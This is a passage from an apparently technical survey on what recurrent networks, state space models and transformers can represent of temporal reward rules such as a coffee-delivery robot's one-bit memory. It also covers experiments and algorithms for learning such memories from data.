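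One swap per step is enough for the bicycle race, because each report swaps two neighbouring riders in the ranking. A single layer can therefore track the whole ranking, which flip-flops and modular counters cannot do.

If the gate can be a product of several such matrices, with the variable eigenvalue of each between −1 and 1, the model can recognise every regular language. This proof also uses the Krohn-Rhodes theorem, and its construction may need up to 2ⁿ layers for an automaton of n states, or 1,024 layers for ten states. Grazzi and colleagues suspect that a number of layers proportional to n would be enough.

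If the input-dependent matrix is unrestricted, one layer can simulate any finite automaton. The layer's state vector has a 1 in the position of the current automaton state and 0 elsewhere, and each input selects the matrix that moves the 1 to its next position.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, show why the usual models fall short of this. The state at step n is a sum of earlier increments, each multiplied by all the gates that came after it. These products of gates reduce to products of ordinary numbers if the gates are diagonal, and to powers of one matrix if the gate is constant. Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute both if they may use gates that test whether at least k inputs are true. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰.

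Tracking the order of five objects through arbitrary exchanges is complete for NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as is widely believed, neither S4 nor Mamba can track the bicycle race on histories of every length, or follow a chess game from the start and end squares of each move. Merrill and colleagues prove this for models whose bits of precision grow with the logarithm of the history's length. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for precision that grows polynomially with the length. These are upper bounds, so they don't imply that the models can solve every problem in TC⁰. They also don't rule out any Past LTL reward, since every star-free language is in TC⁰.

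With a logarithmic number of bits, a layer can track the difference between the numbers of requests and deliveries, using a gate of 1 and an increment of +1 or −1. Alsmann and colleagues prove that diagonal models with this precision can recognise every pattern in Past LTL extended with such counts.

A real network stores numbers in a fixed format, so its counters work only up to some limit. In 16-bit floating-point arithmetic with 11 significant bits, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048. A counter that adds 1 for each request would stop there, and later deliveries would bring it back to zero too early. The coffee bit avoids this problem if each request overwrites the old value instead of adding to it, because its state then never needs to exceed 1.

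## Transformers: what they can represent

A recurrent network compresses the history into a state of fixed size, while a transformer keeps a separate record of every step and searches those records for past information. A transformer can represent every Past LTL formula if this search selects the latest relevant step. Real transformers average over many steps instead, and a transformer that does this may be unable to represent even the coffee rule.

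### How attention works

A transformer represents each step of the history by a vector (a list of numbers), which at first encodes only the events at that step. Each layer updates the vectors using attention. For step n, an attention head computes a query, and for every step m it computes a key and a value. The dot product of the query and the key is the score of step m. The head combines the values according to these scores, and a feedforward network computes the new vector for step n from this combination and the old vector.

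A mask limits which steps an attention head can use. With strict future masking, the head at step n can use only earlier steps. The events at step n are still available because the old vector for that step passes straight through the layer.

Hard attention returns the value of the single step with the highest score. If several steps tie, a fixed rule picks either the latest or the earliest. Soft attention returns a weighted average of all the values, in which step m has the weight

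exp(score of m) / (sum of exp(score of j) over all earlier steps j).

The scores depend only on what happened at a step, so reordering the earlier steps would not change a soft average in the first layer. Most real transformers therefore add a position encoding, which makes the vectors or the scores depend on where a step is in the history. The first theorems below are about transformers without position encodings.

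### Evaluating "since" with hard attention

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) shows how hard attention can evaluate any Past LTL formula. The main case is `a S b`. If b holds now, the formula is true. Otherwise a must hold now, and an attention head attends to the latest earlier step at which b holds or a fails. If b holds there, a has held ever since, so the formula is true. If not, a failed there and b has not held since, so the formula is false. If there is no such step, b has never held, so the formula is also false.

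For the coffee rule, the head scores each step 1 if it has a request or a delivery and 0 otherwise. It selects the highest-scoring step, taking the latest if there is a tie, and copies whether that step had a request.

| Step | Event | Latest earlier step with a request or delivery | Request at that step? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | none | no | 0 |
| 2 | nothing | 1 | yes | 0 |
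| 3 | deliver | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 4 | deliver | 3 | no | 0 |
| 5 | request | 4 | no | 0 |
| 6 | nothing | 5 | yes | 0 |
| 7 | nothing | 5 | yes | 0 |
| 8 | deliver | 5 | yes | 1 |

The fourth column is the monitor's old bit m. One attention head in one layer computes it from scratch at every step, so the network does not have to store it.

The other operators are easier. For `Y φ`, all steps get the same score, so the head attends to the latest one, which is the previous step. For `P φ`, the head attends to any step where φ holds, if there is one. Larger formulas use one layer per level of nesting.

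Yang and colleagues prove that these transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages. Heads that look backwards and break ties by choosing the latest step are enough to recognise all of them. The transformers recognise no other languages because hard attention copies one value instead of mixing several, so each vector has only finitely many possible values, even if the weights are arbitrary real numbers. With two events, there are four possible vectors at the start. After one layer with one head there are at most 4 × 5 = 20, since each step combines its own vector with a copy of one of the four possible vectors or with nothing. For a given query, the possible keys have a fixed ranking by score. A Past LTL formula can therefore describe which vector the head copies: a step with that vector has occurred, no step has had a higher score, and no later step has had an equal score.

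Each additional layer lets a transformer track more patterns. For example, a penalty that applies once k requests have occurred with no delivery between them requires k layers, and adding heads cannot make up for having fewer.

Strict masking, which stops a step from attending to itself, also matters. Standard transformers allow a step to attend to itself, and with hard attention and no position encodings, they recognise only those star-free patterns whose result stays the same when a step is repeated. "An order is open" is such a pattern, but the reward is not, because a rewarded delivery earns nothing when it is repeated. This may not matter for a policy, since the robot only has to track whether an order is open, and the monitor can compute the reward.

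### The latest step or the earliest

Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unique Hard Attention* that the tie-breaking rule changes what a transformer can represent. In the eight-step history, a head that chooses the earliest request or delivery would always return step 1, which is a request. The robot would therefore earn a reward at steps 3, 4 and 8, just as it would under the faulty rule `deliver and P request`.

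Heads that select the latest step can simulate heads that select the earliest. One head marks every candidate that has another candidate before it, and a second head finds the only unmarked one. Heads that select the earliest step cannot simulate heads that select the latest. They cannot read the previous step, for example, because the earliest candidate stays the same however long the history grows. Jerad and colleagues show that transformers whose heads all select the earliest step represent exactly the formulas whose only temporal operator is strict P, which excludes the present step.

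### Soft attention and the coffee rule

In 2025, Li and Cotterell proved that transformers with soft attention, fixed precision, strict masking and no position encodings can also represent exactly the formulas whose only temporal operator is strict P.

Even P needs care, because small weights round to zero when the number of bits is fixed. If a head spreads its weight evenly over too many requests, every weight rounds to zero, and the head returns 0 as if there had been no request. Li and Cotterell fix this with a second head that attends to steps that have a request and where the first head still returned 1. There are only a few such steps, so the second head's weights do not round to zero. The table shows the extreme case in which a head can cover only one step.

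| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request now | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head: earlier request | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Request now and first head returns 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head: earlier step of that kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either head returns 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The coffee rule lies outside this class, because its automaton keeps returning to states it has left.

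Such a network goes wrong if the history request, nothing, deliver, nothing repeats for long enough. Once a strict P formula becomes true, it stays true, so each P changes value at most once in a history. The current event is the same at every empty step, so the verdict there depends only on the P's. If the formula contains r of them, its verdict can change at most r times across the empty steps. The correct verdict changes from each empty step to the next, so the formula is wrong by the (r + 2)th empty step.

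If an agent runs forever, every P eventually stops changing. From then on, the network's output depends only on the current step, so the robot does no better than the one without memory in the first coffee example.

An agent that works in episodes can avoid this if each episode has at most k orders. An automaton can then move through "no order yet", "first order open", "first order served", "second order open" and so on without returning to a state it has left. A soft-attention transformer can represent this automaton, but a network built this way has to grow with k.

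Many useful rewards need only this kind of memory. In the table, P excludes the present step.

| What earns the reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| The first delivery only | `deliver and not P deliver` |
| Every delivery once there has been a request | `deliver and P request` |
| The first delivery after the first request | `deliver and P request and not P(deliver and P request)` |
| Request, delivery and delivery in that order, with any gaps | `deliver and P(deliver and P request)` |
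| The 16th delivery | `deliver`, with exactly 15 deliveries before it |

These rewards all concern milestones that no later event can undo, whereas under the coffee rule each delivery cancels the request before it. Jerad and colleagues suggest that the same limit explains why trained transformers struggle with the flip-flop task, which requires recalling the most recently written symbol.

### Adding a window of one step

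Some transformers include local attention, whose heads can use only the last k steps. Designers usually add it to save computation, which then grows in proportion to the length of the history instead of its square. In 2026, Li and Cotterell proved that it also lets soft attention represent more patterns. A head limited to the previous step computes Y, and transformers that combine such heads with ordinary ones can represent exactly the patterns expressed by formulas with P and Y. The added patterns include `deliver and Y request` and the strict alternation of pick-up and drop-off without idle steps.

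Attention heads with larger windows can represent less. A head with a window of four steps can detect that a request occurred in the last four steps but cannot always identify which step. Heads with a window of one can recover the same information by passing it from step to step, although this may take four layers instead of one.

These transformers still cannot represent the coffee rule, because it needs S. But the designer can change the rule so that an unserved request lapses after k steps. The last k steps then always determine whether an order is open, and heads with a window of one are enough to represent the new rule.

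### Position encodings

Many current language models use rotary position encodings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so that the attention score depends on the distance between the two steps. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect on what a transformer can represent depends on whether the rotations ever repeat.

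If every rotation returns to its starting angle after a whole number of steps, soft attention represents exactly the formulas with P and modular predicates, which test the remainder when the step number is divided by a fixed number. Such a network can reward every second step, which Past LTL cannot express. It still cannot check whether a delivery has ever come directly after a request, because that requires Y. It cannot track the coffee order either. If all the rotations repeat after M steps and the events come M steps apart, the position encoding is the same at each event, and the argument about P applies again.

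Conventional rotary encodings never repeat exactly. One of their rotations is 1 radian per step. A head can use it to read the step k places back by giving step m the score

C cos(n − k − m),

which is highest at m = n − k. With fixed precision, the right step needs a clear lead over all the others. But a step 44 places further back has turned by almost exactly seven full circles, so its score is 0.9998C. At 710 places further back, the gap is less than two billionths of C. The head therefore works only up to some length that depends on the precision. Using several rotation speeds together can extend the range. Within it, conventional rotary encodings provide Y, much as local attention does. Jerad and colleagues conclude that neither kind of encoding gives transformers the general ability to track a state that the flip-flop task requires.

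Encodings that favour recent steps come closer to choosing the latest one. In their 2025 paper, Jerad and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the success of ALiBi, which lowers a step's score in proportion to its distance. Suppose a request has the value 1, a delivery −1 and an empty step 0, and the weights fall by a factor of three with each step back. All the events before the latest one then have at most half its weight in total, since 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2, so the sign of the weighted average shows whether an order is open. But after 100 empty steps the average is around 10⁻⁴⁸ or 10⁻⁴⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Giving requests and deliveries a higher score than empty steps would extend the range, but with a fixed number of bits some limit remains.

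A transformer with hard attention and periodic position encodings can represent full Past LTL extended with modular predicates. It can represent both the coffee rule and a reward for every second step, but still not a reward for every second delivery.

### Precision and counting

Soft attention can do something that hard attention cannot, which is to compare quantities. Suppose a head gives all earlier steps the same weight, and requests, deliveries and empty steps have the values 1, −1 and 0. Its output is

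(requests − deliveries) / (number of earlier steps),

so its sign shows which event has been more frequent. After a million steps, one extra request changes this output by only a millionth, so the precision has to grow with the history. Yang, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers*, describe an exact result for transformers that use unlimited precision inside attention and fixed precision elsewhere. They match a temporal logic with counting operators.

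A count can sometimes replace the coffee bit. If every request gets exactly one delivery before the next request, an order is open exactly when there have been more requests than deliveries. This fails when someone asks twice before a delivery. After request, request, deliver, the difference is still 1, although no order is open. If the robot makes unrequested deliveries, the difference can be zero or negative while an order is open.

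The number of layers in a counting network also limits how many switches between two events it can track. With k layers, the network can check that a history consists of at most k alternating blocks of a's and b's, but it cannot check this for k + 1 blocks.

### Choosing the next action at every step

Most of these theorems concern a network that reads a complete history and then accepts or rejects it. A policy or a language model instead chooses an output at every step. Yang and colleagues count a history as accepted if the network allows every choice in it, and they show that networks used this way can sometimes represent more patterns.

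Strict alternation is the simplest case. A network that permits a drop-off only after a pick-up, and a pick-up only at the start or after a drop-off, needs no attention, because the latest event determines which event may come next. But soft attention with fixed precision cannot recognize the same pattern if the network must give a single verdict on the whole history. Checking every choice instead only adds the equivalent of one Y inside an H, so soft attention with fixed precision still cannot handle a repeating "pick-up, pick-up, drop-off" pattern. For hard attention with full Past LTL, checking every choice rather than giving a single verdict makes no difference to what the network can represent.

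Choosing actions step by step does not help the coffee robot either. If it let a soft-attention network follow the rule "deliver only when an order is open" exactly, a formula whose only temporal operators are P and Y could express that rule, and no such formula exists.

However, the robot could write a one-bit note at each step and receive it as part of its next input. The note can hold the coffee bit, so the network only has to apply the monitor's update rule. This makes the whole system recurrent, with the memory outside the transformer.

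### Small networks and enormous automata

Searching a stored history can also make a transformer very compact. Suppose 1,024 people can order coffee, and every request and delivery comes with the person's badge number, written as ten binary digits. When the robot makes a delivery, a hard-attention head can look for the latest earlier event with the same badge number. If the digits are coded as 1 and −1, a matching badge number gets an attention score of 10 and any other gets at most 8. The head copies the event and its badge number, and the feedforward network checks that the numbers match, in case this person has never appeared before.

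For the same task, a monitor or a recurrent network with fixed precision needs 1,024 bits, one for each person. A Past LTL formula needs at least 1,024 temporal operators, and an automaton needs 2¹⁰²⁴ states. The transformer only needs to compare ten digits because it keeps the whole history, and the size of a network does not include that storage.

Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that gaps of this size occur in general. For some families of patterns, the smallest Past LTL formula or recurrent network is exponentially larger than a hard-attention transformer, and the smallest automaton is doubly exponentially larger. Their proof uses transformers that accept only histories containing a correctly numbered list, in which attention compares each entry with the one before it. A transformer whose size is polynomial in N can enforce a count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, so the shortest history it accepts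 is at least about that long. If an automaton accepts any history, it accepts one with fewer steps than the automaton has states, so an equivalent automaton needs at least about 2 to the power 2ᴺ states. The gaps cannot be much wider, because every hard-attention transformer has an equivalent formula of at most exponential size.

This compactness makes transformers hard to verify. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that deciding whether a transformer accepts any history at all is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two transformers agree on every history. The known algorithms take doubly exponential time in the worst case. For an automaton, a simple search through its states answers the first question. Testing short histories is not enough, because the shortest history that a small transformer accepts may be too long to run. A network that has learned the coffee rule might be much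 easier to check, but a general tool cannot rely on that.

### How far the theorems apply to real transformers

Real transformers match none of these models exactly. They use soft attention, so the hard-attention theorem probably overstates what they can represent. Yang and colleagues defend the hard-attention model on the grounds that trained transformers often concentrate their attention on very few steps. They also point to a case where the model better predicts what transformers learn. Hard-attention transformers cannot compute whether the number of events is odd or even. Some soft-attention transformers can in principle, but trained transformers do not learn to do it in practice.

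The soft-attention theorem may understate what real transformers can represent, because it leaves out position encodings. In the conference version of their 2025 paper, *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell call their model a "restricted idealization". Rounding also has far less effect in ordinary use than in the proofs. In their experiments, a head could always attend to the whole history without its weights vanishing.

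The theorems also concern a single network that must be correct on histories of every length, whereas a real transformer has a maximum context. Up to any fixed length, a large enough soft-attention transformer can represent every pattern, because an automaton can branch at each step and never return to an earlier state. The negative results therefore don't prove that a real network must fail on the coffee rule within its context, but they are a reason to expect trouble as the number of orders grows. Regardless of these results, a transformer can't use a request that has dropped out of its context.

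When later events keep resetting a reward, the safest design is still to give the transformer the monitor's bit as an input. Another option is to combine attention with recurrent layers, which Jerad and colleagues mention as a way to track states.

Alsmann and colleagues use the same logics to compare transformers with state space models. The table covers histories of any length, with fixed precision and no position encodings. "Star-free models" are of two kinds: hard-attention transformers that break ties by choosing the latest step, and state space models with non-negative diagonal gates. "Recurrent" means a network with unrestricted connections between its neurons.

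| Reward pattern | Soft attention | Soft attention with a one-step window | Star-free models | Recurrent | What can help where the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first delivery only | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| A delivery one or two steps after a request | no | yes | yes | yes | rotary encoding, up to a limited length |
| The first delivery after each request | no | no | yes | yes | a limit on the number of orders, or requests that lapse |
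| Any delivery on an even-numbered step | no | no | no | yes | periodic position encoding |
| Every second delivery | no | no | no | yes | state space model with negative gates |
| A delivery when requests outnumber deliveries | no | no | no | no | precision that grows with the history |

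## What trained networks and agents have learned, and how to test one

In training experiments, some networks have failed to learn the coffee bit even though they can represent it, while others that can't represent it exactly have approximated it well enough to pass an ordinary test. These experiments also suggest which tests would show a designer what a particular robot has learned.

### The flip-flop task

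*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) turns the one-bit memory into a task for language models. Each string is a list of instructions, each with a bit. A "write" stores its bit, while the bit after an "ignore" is random and has no effect. After a "read", the network has to give the bit from the latest write. For example, after write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read, the correct answer is 0. If writing 1 stands for a request and writing 0 for a delivery, the answer to a read shows whether an order is open.

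The training strings had 256 instructions, of which about 10% were writes, 10% reads and 80% ignores. The test strings were the same length, but ignores made up 98% of the instructions in sparse strings and only 10% in dense ones. The mix determines how far back the network has to look. Late in a training string, only about 3 in 100,000 reads have no write among the 100 instructions before them. In a sparse string, 37% of such reads have none.

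A single-layer LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network whose gates control what it stores, answered every read correctly in all 100 training runs, using a twentieth of the training data. Transformers could appear perfect on strings with the training mix, but they made occasional errors on both sparse and dense strings. Their error rate varied between runs with different random seeds, and even within a single run.

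The errors on sparse strings fit a known weakness of soft attention, which is that the right step gets less weight as the number of other steps grows. If a head scores the right step 6 points higher than every other step, that step gets 89% of the weight among 50 others but only 45% among 500. The errors on dense strings need another explanation, because the latest write is usually close. In those strings, the head has to give the latest write more weight than many similar earlier ones. Liu and colleagues show in a simplified model that attention can strongly favor the wrong write unless the model's weights meet an exact condition.

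They also tried to remove the errors. The most effective methods pushed attention to concentrate on a few steps and made errors about ten times rarer, but no method eliminated them. Whether that is good enough depends on the use. A coffee robot that misjudges one order in a thousand may be acceptable, but at the same error rate, a computation that needs 500 correct look-ups in a row would go wrong 39% of the time.

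The LSTM's perfect record covers only strings of 256 instructions, and Liu and colleagues note that recurrent networks may fail when the gap is extremely long. During training, the network also received the right answer after every read, which is far more help than a robot gets from occasional rewards.

### Training on short strings and testing on long ones

The flip-flop tests changed the mix of instructions but not the length. In their 2026 paper on local attention, Li and Cotterell tested whether networks could track the same patterns in longer strings. They trained five-layer transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, with 512 strings at each length. They ran each setting 15 times, combining five random seeds with three learning rates. The main score was the longest perfect length, the length up to which a network made no mistakes.

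The table gives the mean score over the runs, with the best run in brackets, for networks without position encodings. The patterns are translated into coffee events where possible. The highest possible score is 500.

| Pattern | Operators needed | Ordinary heads only | Half the heads limited to the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first event was a request | P | 359 (500) | 494 (500) |
| A delivery at some time after a request | P | 459 (500) | 484 (500) |
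| The last event was a request | Y | 53 (74) | 500 (500) |
| A delivery directly after a request, at any time | P and Y | 61 (85) | 452 (500) |
| Strict alternation | P and Y | 81 (132) | 436 (500) |
| An order is open at closing time | S | 65 (100) | 73 (114) |
| Matching brackets, at most two deep | S | 137 (320) | 82 (126) |

The closing-time pattern is very close to the coffee rule. Its four letters can stand for a request, a delivery, an empty step and a sign that the office has closed. A string belongs to the language if an order is open at the end and no request or delivery has come since the office closed. Without the closing sign, the condition is just that an order is open.

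The best runs follow the theory. At least one run was perfect up to length 500 whenever the kind of network can represent the pattern, and no run was when it can't. The average run sometimes did worse. Ordinary heads can represent "the first event was a request", but on average they began to make mistakes at around length 360. The theory also doesn't predict which networks do best when none is perfect. On the closing-time pattern, the best networks had heads with a window of two steps, which can represent less than heads with a window of one. They stayed perfect up to length 203 on average and 455 in the best run, but their average accuracy was 99.9%, so a designer who looked only at accuracy would think they had learned the rule.

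A perfect score can be misleading. Among the networks with rotary encodings, the one with a four-step window on every head scored 100% on the bracket pattern at every length, in all 15 runs. But information in such a network travels at most four steps per layer, so its verdict depends only on the last 20 symbols. Reversing the first two brackets in a long string of matched pairs, ()()…(), makes the string wrong, yet the network must give both versions the same verdict. It could score 100% only because the test contained no such pair of strings.

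Jerad and colleagues followed the same procedure in their 2026 paper on rotary encodings. With rotations designed to repeat after a whole number of steps, their networks were perfect up to length 500 on two patterns, even length and strict alternation, as the theory allows. Sinusoidal encodings, an older kind that adds position information directly to each step's vector, can also represent both patterns if the encodings repeat in the same way, but networks using them did no better than guessing. Jerad and colleagues suggest this may be because later layers overwrite the position information.

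Networks with conventional rotary encodings learned neither pattern perfectly. These encodings also made old events harder to use. On "the first event was a request", networks without position encodings stayed perfect up to length 470 on average. These networks also received a start marker, unlike those in the table. With conventional rotary encodings, the average fell to between 147 and 403, depending on a constant that sets the rotation speeds. The usual value gave the lowest average of the seven tested.

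### How long the training histories must be

Suppose a robot should earn a reward only for its tenth delivery. If no training episode contains more than nine deliveries, the robot's experience fits the rule "no delivery ever earns a reward" equally well, and more episodes of the same kind will not help it distinguish the two rules.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, turn this observation into a theorem about transformers with soft attention, fixed precision and no position encodings. Each of these networks corresponds to an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. To compare a trained network with the target, they build another automaton of this kind that tracks both networks at once and moves to a final "disagree" state as soon as their outputs differ.

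Let C be the largest number of state changes on any path through the comparison automaton. If the networks disagree on some history, deleting every step that leaves the automaton's state unchanged gives a history of at most C steps on which they still disagree. A trained network that matches the target on all histories of up to C steps therefore matches it on all histories.

Real training uses a random sample. Let s be the number of possible inputs at each step, K the maximum length of the training histories and N their number. At every step the comparison automaton either moves forward, with probability at least 1/s, or has nowhere left to go. The error rate on longer histories is then at most

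constant / (N × a),

where a is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials with a success rate of 1/s. The constant depends on the two networks and the desired confidence. The table shows what this means for s = 4 and C = 10.

| Training length K | Probability a | Relative number of histories needed | Relative number of steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | about 10 million |
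| 20 | 1.4% | 72 | about 1,440 |
| 40 | 56% | 1.8 | about 71 |
| 80 | over 99% | 1.0 | about 80 |

Doubling the length of the histories from 10 to 20 reduces the number needed by a factor of about 15,000. Beyond a length of about s × C, longer histories help little, and a designer would do better to collect more histories than longer ones.

Henry and colleagues checked the pattern with ordinary training on three families of tasks. The networks had to detect at least k alternating blocks of two letters, detect that all k letters of an alphabet had occurred, or list the letters that had so far followed the current one. The tests used strings five times as long as the training strings, and the researchers kept only runs in which the network fitted all its training data. More complicated targets needed more and longer strings. Longer training strings often replaced a much larger number of short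 ones, as the theorem predicts. The size of the trained network mattered little.

A designer can't get a usable number from the theorem, because its constants depend on how many different values the hardware can represent and are far too large for real networks. The proof also replaces gradient training with an idealised learner, such as one that draws random weights until they fit all the data. Henry and colleagues cite a proof that, for transformers whose precision grows with the history, no computable formula gives a sufficient training length in the worst case.

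The theorem covers the coffee rule only if each episode has at most k orders. Training then has to include episodes with k orders, because a robot trained only on days with three orders has no experience that determines what to do about a fourth.

### How many examples a memory needs

Learning theorists measure the difficulty of a pattern by its sample complexity, the number of labelled examples needed to choose a nearly optimal rule from a given class. Ishigami and Tani proved in 1997 that, for the class of all automata with n states and k input letters, this number grows in proportion to k × n × log n. If ten people can order coffee and at most one event happens at each step, there are 21 letters, counting the empty step, and 1,024 memory states. The product is then about 215,000.

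Ronca, Knorozova and De Giacomo (2022), in *Automata Cascades*, show that a learner needs much less data if it knows that the memory is a chain of simple parts. When a learner chooses from a finite set of candidates, the number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the size of that set. In the coffee case, suppose the learner knows that the memory is ten flip-flops, each with one event that sets it and another that resets it. There are 20 × 19 = 380 choices for each flip-flop and 380¹⁰ for all ten, which is about 2⁸⁶. The base-2 logarithm is then about 86, instead of 215,000 without that knowledge, and the number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion.

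In general, Ronca and colleagues find that the amount of data needed for a chain of d parts grows in proportion to d × log d, if the choices for each part stay fixed. In their main example, an agent must collect certain materials before it can use a factory. With d tasks, the amount of data needed grows like d², while the number of states an ordinary automaton needs grows like 2ᵈ.

These results describe how much data learning needs, not how much computation. A few hundred examples may be enough to identify the right member of a class even when nobody knows a fast way to find it, and Ronca and colleagues leave learning algorithms to future work. For chains of neurons, Knorozova and Ronca point to recurrent cascade correlation, a 1990 method that adds one recurrent neuron at a time during training. The bounds also assume that the learner is given labelled histories from a fixed source, but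 a robot produces its own histories, and few of them earn a reward before it is trained.

### The Cookie Domain

*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) extends a 2019 study of agents that have to find their own memory. Its running example, the Cookie Domain, has three rooms joined by a hallway. When the agent presses a button in the orange room, a cookie appears at random in the green or the blue room. Eating the cookie earns a reward of 1, and the agent can then press the button again. Pressing it before eating the cookie removes that cookie and places a new one at random. The agent sees only the room it is in.

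Computing the reward here takes no memory, because "the agent has just eaten a cookie" is an event at the current step. But the agent needs memory to act well. In the hallway, it sees the same thing whether or not it has pressed the button, and whether or not it has already found the blue room empty. The paper compares three reward machines that all give the correct reward.

| States | What the memory records | Enough to act well? | Enough to predict what the agent will see? |
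|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | no | no |
| 3 | press the button, check the blue room, or go to the green room | yes | no |
| 4 | no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, in the green room, or in the blue room | yes | yes |

Distinguishing four states takes two bits, and a monitor built from the reward formula would supply neither. In the coffee example, the same bit determines both the reward and the right action, but only because the robot can observe everything else that matters. If it could not see whether the coffee machine was empty, it would have to remember that too.

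This rules out the simplest way to learn a memory, which is to look for the smallest machine that explains the rewards. In the Cookie Domain, that search would return the one-state machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead look for the machine whose states best predict the agent's next observations. They found that the best method was a local search with restarts, which makes small changes to a candidate machine and keeps the ones that improve it. The agent trains its policy with the current machine while collecting more experience.

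In three environments with hidden information, the reward-machine method clearly outperformed A3C, PPO and ACER, three standard training methods with recurrent networks as memory. The comparison shows that a recurrent network able to hold two bits does not necessarily learn to do so from rewards. It is weaker evidence about learning without a designer's help, because the reward-machine method starts with event detectors for the room's colour, the cookie and the button, and its search only has to put a handful of relevant events in order.

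Hidden information also causes problems when every memory state is updated after each step. Suppose the agent enters the blue room and finds a cookie. That experience is impossible in the memory state "the cookie is in the green room", so using it to update that state's estimates distorts them. The coffee robot avoids the problem because its surroundings behave the same way whether or not an order is open.

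### Learning an automaton from rewards

If the reward depends on events the agent can observe, the agent can try to learn the monitor directly. Gaon and Brafman combined two reinforcement learning algorithms with two classic methods for learning automata.

The first method, L\*, chooses histories and checks whether each one earns a reward. Once the results are sufficient to define an automaton, it proposes one and keeps it until a counterexample turns up. For the coffee rule, it might start with single steps and find that neither a request nor a delivery alone is rewarded. It then proposes a one-state machine that never gives a reward, and keeps it until the robot happens to deliver a cup after a request. This counterexample shows that a history with an open request differs from the empty history, because a delivery is rewarded only after the former. L\* then adds a state for an open request,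 finds that a rewarded delivery leads to a third state, and completes the machine after a few more histories.

The second method, EDSM, arranges whatever histories the robot has collected in a tree, with one state for every beginning of a history, and then merges states that the data do not distinguish. A merge can be wrong if the history that would rule it out is missing. Suppose the robot has never delivered a cup without a request. EDSM may then merge "no order yet" with "order open", since neither has earned a reward, and the resulting machine rewards a delivery that nobody asked for. An early mistake also affects all later merges.

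In the simplest experiment, the agent chose among several levers and earned a reward for sequences such as pulling lever 1 four times and then lever 3. A learner without memory settles on a single lever and earns nothing. Learners that received the correct automaton had solved the task by the first evaluation, after 100,000 steps. L\* did much better than EDSM because the agent can perform any sequence of pulls.

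The second environment was a 5-by-5 grid with stains to clean and fruit to collect. Moves went in the intended direction 60% of the time. The table shows results for R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of the environment and favours actions it has rarely tried. Each run lasted 25 million steps.

| What earns the reward | Automaton given | EDSM | L\* | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up fruit after cleaning all stains | optimal after about 2 million steps | close to optimal after about 8 million | failed | failed |
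| Picking up fruit directly after two moves to the right | optimal after about 6 million | stuck below the optimum | optimal after about 10 million | no reward |
| Either of these | best policy after about 5 million | below the optimum after about 8 million | below the optimum after about 8 million | no reward |

L\* struggled because the robot could not reliably carry out the histories that L\* needed to test. A plan of ten moves works exactly as intended only 0.6% of the time. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the program recorded the history as unrewarded, which could be wrong. As a result, L\* produced a large automaton for the first reward that fitted the particular map.

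Both methods also depended on what the robot had tried. Once it had found one reward, it tended to repeat the same route, so it rarely produced the histories that would have revealed another. Gaon and Brafman prove that the L\* versions eventually reach an optimal policy if exploration never stops, but they give no bound on how long this takes.

Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, make the search more efficient by assuming that the agent already knows how its environment works and can return to the start at any time. For each history L\* needs, the program can then calculate which actions are most likely to produce it. A domain expert also names an average reward the agent should be able to reach. If the current machine falls short of it, the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample. The agent's expected reward eventually reaches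 at least the expert's value. Knowing the environment in advance is a strong assumption for a robot in a new office.

### Learning a formula from examples

A formula is easier to read than an automaton with twenty states, so some researchers search for formulas directly. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, describe an office robot that empties waste bins. In one good run, it visits an office and then the waste container, while in a bad run it visits them in the opposite order. The formula "the office, and the container some time later" separates the two. When two more bad runs have the right order but pass through a wet area, the algorithm adds "never the wet area".

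The number of possible formulas grows roughly sevenfold with each added symbol, and finding the smallest one that separates good from bad runs is NP-hard even for very restricted logics. Raha and colleagues' program therefore first lists formulas that describe events in a fixed order, then combines them with "and" and "or" until they fit the data. It can usually return a formula early and improve it given more time. To cope with noise, it can accept a formula that misclassifies a small share of the runs.

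Their logic leaves out "until", the future counterpart of "since", and a learner with the past version of that restriction could not find the coffee rule. It might not notice. Take the five short histories that expose the most likely mistakes in a hand-written coffee formula. The formula

`deliver and P request and not Y deliver`

gives the right reward on all five without using S. It fails on request, deliver, nothing, deliver, where it pays for the second cup. A single empty step is enough to separate the two rules, but only if the examples include it.

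### Extracting an automaton from a trained policy

The designer can also use L\* to examine a finished policy. For each trial, the designer feeds the network a chosen sequence of events, places the simulated robot beside the coffee machine, and records whether it brews a cup. This requires no real deliveries, and the robot's unreliable movements no longer matter. If the policy has learned the coffee bit, L\* needs only seven trials to build a two-state automaton. These trials test the empty history, each of the three single events, and a request followed by each of the three.

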